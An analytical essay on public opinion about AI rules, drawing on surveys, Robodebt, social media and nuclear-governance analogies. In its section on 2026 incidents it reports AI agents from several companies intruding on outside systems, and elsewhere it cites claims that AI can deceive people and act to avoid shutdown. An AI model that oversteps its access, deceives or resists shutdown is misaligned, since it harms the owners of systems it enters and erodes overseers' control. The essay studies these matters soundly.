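The Australian government expected Robodebt to influence public opinion of government AI for the foreseeable future. In *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet acknowledged that Robodebt was not AI, but thought that "for most people this distinction will be irrelevant". The prediction is sensible, but the only member of the public the department quoted on this point said that Robodebt had undermined his confidence in the public service and government, and didn't mention AI. The media scholar Terry Flew also wrote, in *The other cost of Robodebt*, that the scheme had damaged trust in AI and automation, but he gave no measurement.

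PM&C's *Summary of insights from the surveys* describes a representative survey of 5,039 Australians that could have tested the department's prediction, but none of its three questions on AI mentioned Robodebt. Unemployed people trusted the government's use of AI less than average, as we would expect if Robodebt mattered, because the scheme pursued people who had been on benefits. But women and people outside the big cities were also less trusting, and trust varied much more with knowledge of AI. Among people who said they knew AI very well, 70% trusted the government to use it responsibly to speed up services, compared with 12% of those who knew nothing about it.

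General trust in public services has also held up. It was 61% in PM&C's briefing and 62% in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025* (2025), two years after a public inquiry exposed Robodebt's failings in detail. The scheme ended before the first figure, though, so it may have done some of its damage to trust by then.

When Australians explain in their own words why they dislike AI, they mostly give reasons other than past scandals. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65% agreed that AI creates more problems than it solves, up from 57% in 2023. The five most common reasons were weaker critical thinking and creativity (20%), errors (19%), environmental harm (18%), misinformation and job losses.

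That question was about AI in general, and people might think of Robodebt only when the government is using AI. In a more relevant 2026 survey in New South Wales, 70% were concerned about the state government's use of AI and automated decisions that affect the public, according to Digital Watch's *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches*. Some of them may well have been thinking of Robodebt, but people in countries without such a scandal might also dislike having a computer decide their benefits.

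### A precedent for public servants

The best evidence that Robodebt affects opinion of AI comes from interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of them had become more cautious about generative AI because of the inquiry into Robodebt. *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service* (Dickinson, Hart and colleagues), which describes the same research for a wider audience, changes "some" to "many". Neither version gives a number, which would not have meant much anyway because the researchers found their interviewees partly through professional networks and referrals.

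One of the public servants interviewed said that most of Robodebt's problems "were at a human level", because people had not taken their existing duties seriously. The interviewees widely agreed that humans must oversee AI in policy work. Someone who takes this view of Robodebt will want clear responsibility for decisions and a way to appeal them, but has little reason to want a pause in AI development.

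Australian public servants also had unusually good reasons to remember Robodebt, since their own profession was responsible and some of its senior members faced disciplinary action. Even among them, the lesson did not spread by itself. Casey and Maley found in *Robodebt and the limits of learning* that, in the first six months after the inquiry, more than a quarter of public servants received no message from their leaders about what the crisis meant. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* reports that 50 of 113 agencies sent no such message.

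### What people in Britain talked about instead

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports at length the views of 47 people who joined workshops run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. None of their published comments on AI refers to Horizon, Robodebt or the Dutch affair. Participants might have been expected to mention Horizon, because a television drama had made it one of Britain's biggest news stories in January 2024. The workshops began late that year in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, a district of London. O'Keeffe cites the Dutch case in the executive summary, which fits the pattern of experts making comparisons that the public does not.

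Most of the precedents that participants drew on had little to do with computers. In Belfast, a man who had worked with trade unions and local government predicted that AI would mean "brown envelopes", or bribes. Another group there played officials deciding whether police should use facial recognition. They rejected it because they did not trust the body that oversees the police and thought Northern Ireland's old grievances were still unresolved. Yet in a national survey, 88% of people in Northern Ireland had seen benefits in the technology.

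In Brixton, where people often wait a long time for mental health care, all the participants agreed that AI should not diagnose mental illness. A young asylum seeker in Belfast was frightened by the thought of AI helping to decide cases like his.

People in these workshops judged AI largely by the institution that would use it. Mad cow disease had similarly affected what Europeans thought of food ministries. If people typically judge AI this way, a scandal that didn't involve computers could still affect opinion of AI, but perhaps only of AI used by the organization that caused the scandal. The workshops had 47 participants, too few to show how common this is, and they were about AI and the public good, so nobody asked participants which scandals they remembered.

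### Why opt-in polls don't count

A news site could ask its readers whether Robodebt or Horizon had put them off AI, and thousands might say yes. The result would be worthless as a measure of public opinion, because readers decide for themselves whether to answer. Suppose that only 10% of readers connect Robodebt with AI, but that they are nine times as likely to vote as everyone else. Their share of the votes would be:

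(0.10 × 9) ÷ (0.10 × 9 + 0.90 × 1) = 50%

A bigger poll would not help, since another 10,000 readers who chose to vote would have the same bias. A poll at the end of an article about the scandal also has the problem that everyone who votes has just been reminded of it.

PM&C's research shows how large the difference can be. Besides running a representative survey, the department invited anyone interested to fill in a questionnaire, and 133 people did. About a third of these volunteers called themselves well informed about AI, while 57% of people in the representative survey said they knew little or nothing about it. Nine in ten volunteers thought rules for AI were "very important" to their trust in it, compared with about two in three people in the representative survey. The man whose confidence Robodebt had undermined was one of the volunteers.

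### The lesson of social media

Social media is a more likely precedent than any of the three official scandals, because most people have used it themselves. American legislators from both parties have cited it as a reason to act on AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better with AI. A month later, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed denying AI companies the legal immunity that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. In 2025 the Republican Marsha Blackburn opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, partly because Congress had still not passed a law to protect children online.

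Their argument is mainly about timing. Governments waited to see what social media would do, and by the time the harm was obvious, the companies had billions of users and could afford to fight any new rule. Australia did not bar children under 16 from having social media accounts until December 2025, more than 20 years after Facebook began. AI has spread even faster, so a government that waits for proof of harm may again act too late.

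The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that nobody knows at that stage what harm it will do. Early rules for social media might easily have targeted the wrong harms. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill to make many schools and libraries block social networks, because members were worried about sexual predators. The bill, which died in the Senate, would have done nothing about the recommendation algorithms that people now blame for spreading lies and keeping teenagers online.

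The history of social media therefore supports acting early more than it supports any particular rule. People who blame legal immunity for social media's harms will want AI companies to be liable, while those who blame secrecy will want the companies to publish their test results. The case for acting early best supports a rule that lawmakers can easily revise, since they will probably guess wrong about some of the harms.

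To share the legislators' view, people would have to believe that social media has done harm, that earlier rules would have prevented much of it, and that AI is similar enough for the same lesson to apply. Polls give good evidence only that the public holds the first belief. Most Americans think social media has been bad for democracy, and they rate AI about as poorly as social media, but the pollsters did not ask them when governments should have acted.

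The British workshops provide some evidence on the third. Many participants thought that digital communication had already weakened relationships and expected AI to "divide and distance" people further, though nobody had asked them to compare the two. But people can expect similar harm without thinking that Parliament missed its chance with Facebook, and a pollster could easily ask about that directly.

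### The AI incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI had its own scandals. Hendrix names three companies whose agents had intruded on outside systems. In late August, OpenAI released its official report on a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had misused government websites. Meta said one of its models had breached another company's systems.

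An agent that enters a system without permission looks like proof that its makers can't control it, even if it does little damage. AI regulation was also becoming an election issue. Hendrix cites a *Washington Post* report that Democrats in the midterm campaign were attacking the Trump administration's resistance to AI rules.

But the incidents could have turned the public against AI only if they came before opinion changed. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and its figures show when their answers changed.

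| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, so its release alone had not yet made much difference. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it, and prominent researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from people using AI and how much from the warnings, but either way it happened about three years before the agent incidents.

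The two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is too small to mean much. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in the latest round, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the previous survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between them is:

√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

Even if the increase was real, it could hardly have been a response to the companies' reports. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June, about two months before OpenAI published its report and more than three months before Anthropic's disclosure. Some news about the breaches may have come out earlier, but most people could not have known the details.

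Young adults are a partial exception to this timeline. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) found that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years, but has kept rising among those under 30. The younger group is too young to remember Chernobyl or the height of the mad cow crisis, and grew up with social media. That would fit the idea that recent technology matters more than old scandals, but Park also reports that young adults worry about AI taking jobs, which is a more direct explanation.

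Polls from the autumn are better suited to detecting an effect, but there is no earlier round with the same wording to compare them with. The share of voters answering "too quickly" was 12 points higher in the Economist/YouGov poll in October than in the Fox News poll in January, but the Fox News question was about the use of AI and the Economist/YouGov question was about its progress. The autumn polls also ended before Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October, so they cannot show how people reacted to it.

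The incidents may still have changed which rules people want. After Three Mile Island, Americans' belief that nuclear plants were safe hardly changed, but the share who wanted operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose sharply. A similar change for AI might not show up in answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement. Fox News could repeat its January question word for word to check whether worry about the pace of AI has changed, but only a repeated question about specific laws would show whether the incidents increased demand for them.

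## Which AI rules people support, and whether history explains the choice

Most people support almost every AI safety rule pollsters describe to them, so it is hard to tell which rules they would choose if they couldn't have them all. It is even harder to tell whether older technology controversies affect that choice.

Some of the highest figures for public support come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports what 5,154 American adults said about narrower rules in July 2026. In Britain, Diffusion asked about a regulator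 in the same survey that collected people's metaphors for AI. The best evidence on international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 64% support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, US |
| Pre-market approval | About 73% support regulation like that for medicines, with extensive testing before release | Future of Life Institute, US |
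| Independent regulator | 78% back powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems | Diffusion, UK |
| Disclosure | 76% to 77% want employers, companies and schools to say when AI is judging people | Rutgers, US |
| Human decisions | Fewer than 10% would let AI decide on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision | Rutgers, US |
| International rules | People chose them about three points more often than national rules | Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries |

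Support for a pause is conditional, as it was in Quinnipiac's poll. Nobody has defined what would count as "proven to be safe," so people who want to wait for that proof might disagree about when a system has met the standard. When asked about AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, 30% said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% or so would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable.

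The comparison with medicines is popular, but people may not take it literally. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette's full report on the institute's survey, ranks the approaches by total support. Regulation like medicines came second and "regulation like software" third, but software came first among men and among households earning at least $100,000. Companies need a regulator's approval to sell a medicine but not to sell most software, so anyone who supported both was probably not choosing between two legal systems.

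Among those who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. People often agree with whatever a survey proposes, especially when they rate each option separately. Rutgers instead asked people to choose between approaches, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That is still a clear majority for strict regulation, but 14 points below the 73% who told the Future of Life Institute that they supported slow, heavily regulated development.

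Disclosure, which stops nobody from using AI, is the least controversial rule. Fewer than 6% of Americans opposed any of the three versions that Rutgers tested. Many people support stricter limits for decisions such as hiring, college admission and parole, where between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. About a third would let it assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole. These answers don't directly measure support for a legal right to deal with a human, since someone might be happy for a machine to approve a loan and want a person only if it refuses.

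### Making people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, divided equally between AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

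- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop them.
- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

People cared most about the aim of the rules. Proposals for safety won roughly 56% of the time, 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Having a government develop the rules added 2.9 points, and so did making them international. The most popular combination, international safety rules developed by governments, won about 59% of the time, while the least popular, national rules developed by companies to promote innovation, won about 41%.

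These preferences are real but fairly mild. People chose whichever proposal appeared first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as its aim. This order effect does not distort the averages, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people had no strong view. Even the least popular combination was rated about 4.5 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the most popular.

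The results also varied a lot by country. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of winning. An asterisk marks a figure that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
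| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, where the preference for safety was weakest. Chinese respondents seem to have wanted their government in charge of AI without wanting it to hold AI back. Within countries, support for regulation in general rose with education and income, but the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. It is therefore hard to infer what people want regulation to do from their agreement that AI "requires regulation."

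International rules increased support most for warfare, by 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The two countries that lead in AI were the least interested in international rules, which is a problem for any international body that would need both to join. The Future of Life Institute's respondents were more enthusiastic, putting international scientific organizations first and national agencies a very close second when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. But a scientific organization sounds less political than a treaty, and the question did not mention giving up national control.

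British opinion on who should write the rules differs widely between the two surveys. Diffusion found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. In the experiment, Britons chose government rules over company rules by only about 53% to 47%. Some of the difference comes from the experiment's method, which measures how much one feature of a proposal matters relative to the others. Someone who wants the government in charge may still pick the companies' proposal if it is the only one of the pair that aims at safety. Diffusion's question combined laws and safety in a single option.

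The experiment tested the purpose of the rules and who would make them, but it didn't test specific rules, such as a pause or an approval process. So it can't show whether people would prefer a regulator like the one for medicines or a law on labelling.

### Perceived risk, knowledge and trust

Lundgren and Tallberg also examined which people agreed more strongly that AI needs regulation. Unlike the main experiment, they did not register this analysis in advance. After they adjusted for other differences, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw it as an opportunity. Those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 points higher than those who didn't. Left–right ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

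Seeing AI as risky was only weakly correlated with wanting regulation, with a simple correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least keen on regulation. Some of the people who gave low scores may not have thought much about AI.

The Future of Life Institute's survey gives some support to the finding on knowledge. People who scored highest on its test of what AI can do ranked regulating AI like medicines first. But the test's correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. A high score therefore partly reflects a belief that AI is dangerous, which would make anyone more likely to want strict rules.

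In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that support for AI rules was linked much more strongly to perceived risk than to trust in government. They analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, which asked about slowing AI down and about banning some kinds of it, such as AI smarter than humans. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, support tended to be 0.49 standard deviations higher for slowing AI and 0.59 higher for the bans. For trust in government, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12.

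Two of the three questions behind that trust score asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, both figures fell to 0.08.

Even this small effect appears only after a statistical adjustment. In the raw data, people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20), because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those people want fewer restrictions. Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI, and found that those who trusted the government more supported restrictions more. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that most people calling for a slowdown trust their government.

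The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate for trust in government was also slightly positive, at 0.12 points, but too uncertain to rule out chance. They asked about confidence in the national government in general, while Bullock and colleagues asked how far people trusted governments as one part of AI systems. Lundgren and Tallberg also combined responses from seven countries, and trusting the government may mean something different in China than in Brazil. Finally, people can easily agree that AI needs some regulation, but a question about a ban requires them to decide whether they want the government to stop something.

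Trust may affect who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated. In the seven-country experiment, people who trusted their government more strongly preferred government rules to company rules, though this result was also exploratory.

By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI in Germany depended strongly on political alignment. The study used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023 and grouped them by the party they planned to vote for. Lundgren and Tallberg instead measured ideology with questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A party can take a position on AI that has little to do with those beliefs, and its supporters may adopt it.

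In the United States, the partisan gap in confidence in AI reversed in less than two years. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, so the parties differed less on regulation than on confidence in AI.

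### A regulator with an off switch

Diffusion played five recorded messages to its British sample to find out how people respond to arguments for particular rules. One proposed giving the government's AI Security Institute independence and legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The others called for paying creators whose work trains AI, giving workers a say, guarding against runaway AI, and encouraging innovation with rules based on risk. As they listened, people moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50, and they gave a considered rating afterwards.

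Diffusion divides the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI, and the groups' scores moved closer together while they listened to the message about the regulator. As the speaker described the regulator's powers, each group's score rose by 11 to 18 points in 12 seconds, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. The average score ended at 72.2.

The groups agreed less once people had thought about the message. Alarmed Populists, the group most worried about AI, rated it 79 after reflection. The Uncertain Middle, who have no settled view and make up 11% of the public, rated it below 66. Agreement on the slider may not mean much, because the message about innovation ended with an even smaller gap there (2.1 points) and then became the most divisive of the five after people had time to reflect.

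In the considered ratings, the message about paying creators scored highest, at 75.4, followed by those about the regulator (72.7) and workers (72.2). The message about innovation scored lowest, at 67.1. The warning about runaway AI, which is closest to what many AI safety researchers worry about, scored lowest at the end of the recording, at 66.1, but its score rose after reflection.

Diffusion concludes that messages work best when they name a culprit, a harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but the five messages also differed in topic, tone and wording, so the test cannot show why some worked better than others. It also did not measure whether a message changed anyone's support for a rule. A separate experiment came closer to measuring this by showing people different versions of a question on regulation. Mentioning Britain's dependence on American technology raised support by ten points,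 compared with two for mentioning competition with China.

Public support for a regulator also depends on who runs it. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, but favourable views of independent regulators exceeded unfavourable ones by 26 points. The AI Security Institute's net rating was −8 points, and 54% had no opinion of it. A government would probably win more public support for a regulator by making it independent of ministers.

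Diffusion also held five online discussion groups with 48 people in April 2026, and some participants mentioned older products and technologies when discussing remedies. One man wanted AI images to carry a clear label "like a packet of cigarettes", enforced by the government as it enforces food labels. A software engineer preferred an approach modelled on aviation safety, with required tests, public incident reports and the withdrawal of systems that had caused harm. But a parent who heard the warning about runaway AI called it scaremongering and compared it to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000.

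### Opposition to data centres

Some of the strongest resistance to AI is to data centres. *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) describes protests against them as reshaping American elections and bringing state regulation into conflict with federal efforts to override it.

People often oppose data centres for reasons other than wanting to pause AI. Pethokoukis observed that neighbours mostly complain about power, land and water. They would have the same complaints about a data centre that wasn't used for AI. A local ban may also do little to slow AI, because a company that can't build in one county can go to another.

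Bullock and colleagues asked Americans in 2023 about a worldwide ban, motivated by safety, on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Support averaged 4.64 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. People who want that ban and people who worry about their electricity bills could campaign for the same moratorium, but they would disagree about when to lift it, because a cheaper power supply would satisfy only those worried about bills.

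Past disputes over nuclear sites involved more dread than disputes over data centres. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the country's most dangerous nuclear waste. Many Nevadans feared radiation, worried that the site would frighten tourists away from Las Vegas, and resented having it forced on them. Data centres provoke some of the same resentment, because residents live with the harms while most of the benefits go elsewhere. But these harms are more familiar than those of nuclear waste, and a company can reduce many of them by paying for its own power or using less water.

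Americans are more willing to live near a nuclear plant than near a data centre. People can oppose a building without dreading it, so local opposition to data centres is poor evidence that AI has inherited a stigma from nuclear power.

An older moratorium suggests that the stated motive can also matter in court. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law does not let states regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because it accepted that California's purpose was economic. If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government, a state that halted data centres over electricity prices might have a stronger legal case than one that did so over AI safety.

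### What these studies can show about history

None of these surveys measured people's attitudes to nuclear power, GM food or any other older controversy alongside their views on AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the public responds to AI much as it does to nuclear energy, where opinions on regulation also follow perceived risk and major events. But their evidence on nuclear energy comes from other researchers' work, and similar reactions alone don't prove that older controversies shaped people's views on AI.

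History could still affect support for AI rules, even though perceived risk is important. If Chernobyl or mad cow disease made people more suspicious of new technology in general, they would probably see AI as riskier, and history's effect would show up in the statistics as an effect of perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for perceived risk in their final analysis, which would hide most of history's influence if there were any.

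Comparing countries gives a rough test of whether history explains the choice. Britain and Germany had the strongest preferences for safety, and both have had long arguments over older technologies, Britain over infected beef and GM food and Germany over nuclear power. But the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. It was also below average in Brazil, which had the radioactive contamination at Goiânia. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in China and India care more about the economic growth AI might bring. That explanation fits the results at least as well as history does, though seven countries are too few to decide between the two.

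Age is another rough test. Compared with adults under 35, agreement that AI needs regulation was 0.18 points higher among people aged 35 to 49, 0.45 points higher among those aged 50 to 64, and 0.60 points higher among those 65 and older. Everyone over 50 is old enough to remember Chernobyl, but agreement rises fairly steadily with age, with no obvious jump at 50.

American Republicans and Democrats swapped positions in less than two years, with Republicans becoming more confident in AI and Democrats less so. Old scandals can't easily explain such a quick change. The presidency changed hands during that time, and the new administration strongly promoted AI, which may explain the change.

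To test whether views of older technologies are linked to support for AI rules, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, and about their general trust in companies and regulators. If, among people with equal trust in institutions, those who disliked nuclear power were more likely to want a pause on AI, that would be the first direct sign of a link. A cautious temperament could still explain both views.

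## How historical comparisons have helped and misled AI policy

Few members of the public compare AI with a reactor or a bomb unless someone suggests it, but researchers who advise governments do so often. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problems:

- how societies first try to control a powerful new technology, as scientists and governments did in the 1940s
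- how rival countries can compete without starting a war or taking reckless risks to stay ahead
- which international institutions and treaties could limit the danger
- how a national regulator can keep the technology safe

Only the work on national regulation is mainly about nuclear power. The rest is mostly about weapons.

Critics object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that an imperfect comparison can still help, partly by supplying concepts that already have precise meanings. One group of researchers combined theories of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

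Historical comparisons can also reveal weaknesses in a plan. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that an AI developer with equally tight security would still leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. A company that plans to build a lead and then use it for safety work may therefore have very little time for that work.

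Finally, nuclear history can widen the range of options that people take seriously. In the 1940s, governments discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Someone who now proposes the same for AI can at least point out that serious officials once considered it for nuclear technology.

The warnings are probably the most useful of these, because they can rule something out. But Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI. The review therefore shows how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it doesn't show whether that comparison leads to better advice than one with aviation or banking. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check whether a different policy would have worked better.

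### How the choice of comparison changes the remedy

People who compare AI with an older technology usually have a remedy in mind, and each remedy works only if certain things are true of AI.

| Comparison | Remedy it suggests for AI | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-proliferation, with an international agency to check | Inspectors can find dangerous work, and outsiders can't easily copy it |
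| Nuclear power | A licence, with inspections and incident reports | Developers can show that the risk is below an agreed level |
| Medicines | Approval before release and monitoring afterwards | A system has known uses to test and changes little after approval |
| The early internet | Restraint by government, with engineers setting standards | Mistakes rarely threaten lives |
| The Industrial Revolution | Retraining, wage insurance and competition law | The main harm is to workers |

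In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and earlier computing in how it spreads. If so, a government could need both safety audits and retraining schemes, and relying on a single comparison would make it neglect one of them.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments had handled them. Which model suits AI, he argues, depends on how AI develops:

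- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, elements of nuclear control may suit it.
- If it poses little risk to safety, governments can fund research and leave most of the rules to the private sector, as the United States did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, rules that researchers help to write, as they did for genetic engineering, may work better than aggressive controls.

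Asking what an AI system costs and what equipment it needs is more practical than asking what AI is "like", because a government can find out the answers. But different AI systems can fit different descriptions, and one system can move between them. For example, training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, but someone who obtains a copy can run it with far less.

Vermeer's history of encryption may be the most relevant to AI, since encryption and AI are both mainly software. For about two decades the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreigners got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. Software makers also built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, which was still causing security problems in 2023. A government that tries to stop people sharing AI models could have similar problems.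 However, Vermeer thinks the dangers of AI are probably greater than those of encryption, so a control that some people evade might still be worth having.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the same history. For Vermeer, the early internet may be the best case for letting the private sector lead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the internet's early years to argue that policymakers should think about safety from the start, because early choices are hard to reverse.

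The comparison with nuclear weapons is just as flexible. Supporters of an international agency use it to argue for cooperation, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use it to argue for deterrence. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they reject three other strategies:

- Leaving developers alone would let terrorists obtain AI that helps them make biological weapons.
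- A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the very abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped.
- An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm China, which might attack it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that countries keep one another in check by threatening to sabotage any project to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both. It also proposes tracking advanced AI chips, much as governments track uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

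Cold War leaders threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas this plan requires a country to strike while its rival is still developing the technology, which is closer to preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A country can also sabotage a project on weaker evidence than a treaty would need, which makes the plan easier to carry out but increases the risk of attacking by mistake.

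Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Nuclear history can make violent proposals like this easier to discuss, as well as bold proposals for cooperation.

### Would a nuclear-style agency work for AI?

The best-known AI policy proposal drawn from nuclear history is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested one in Abu Dhabi in June 2023 (The Star, *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, 2023). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea within a week (Organiser, *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). Altman called for it again at a summit in New Delhi (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026).

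The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. It also publishes safety standards, but it cannot license a reactor or shut one down. An AI agency with the same powers would therefore do little to prevent an AI accident like Chernobyl, and national regulators would have to do that instead.

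Several conditions that made nuclear control possible are missing for AI, or only partly present.

| What helped nuclear control | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Governments recognized a catastrophic danger | Partly. Many officials and scientists warn of one, but governments have no shared view of the risks. |
| Bombs need rare materials that inspectors can measure | Partly. The most powerful models need advanced chips from a few suppliers, but chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. |
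| Nobody can copy a bomb | No. Anyone with a trained model's files can copy them. |
| Governments controlled the early work | No. Private companies lead it. |
| Inspectors can often tell civilian work from military work | Rarely. The same model can serve both. |
| Rival powers saw a shared interest in restraint | Not yet. |
| Countries that accepted limits got help with peaceful uses | It could. Leading countries could share AI's benefits. |

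The best reason to think some nuclear arms control methods would work for AI is that chips can be counted. Hatz cites a study of arms control by Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become as manageable as it is with a nuclear one if countries focus on chips and prepare early. But counting chips would mostly help monitor the training of new models, and would do much less about a finished model whose files had leaked.

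Even agreement about the danger would not be enough. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the raw materials for bombs and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

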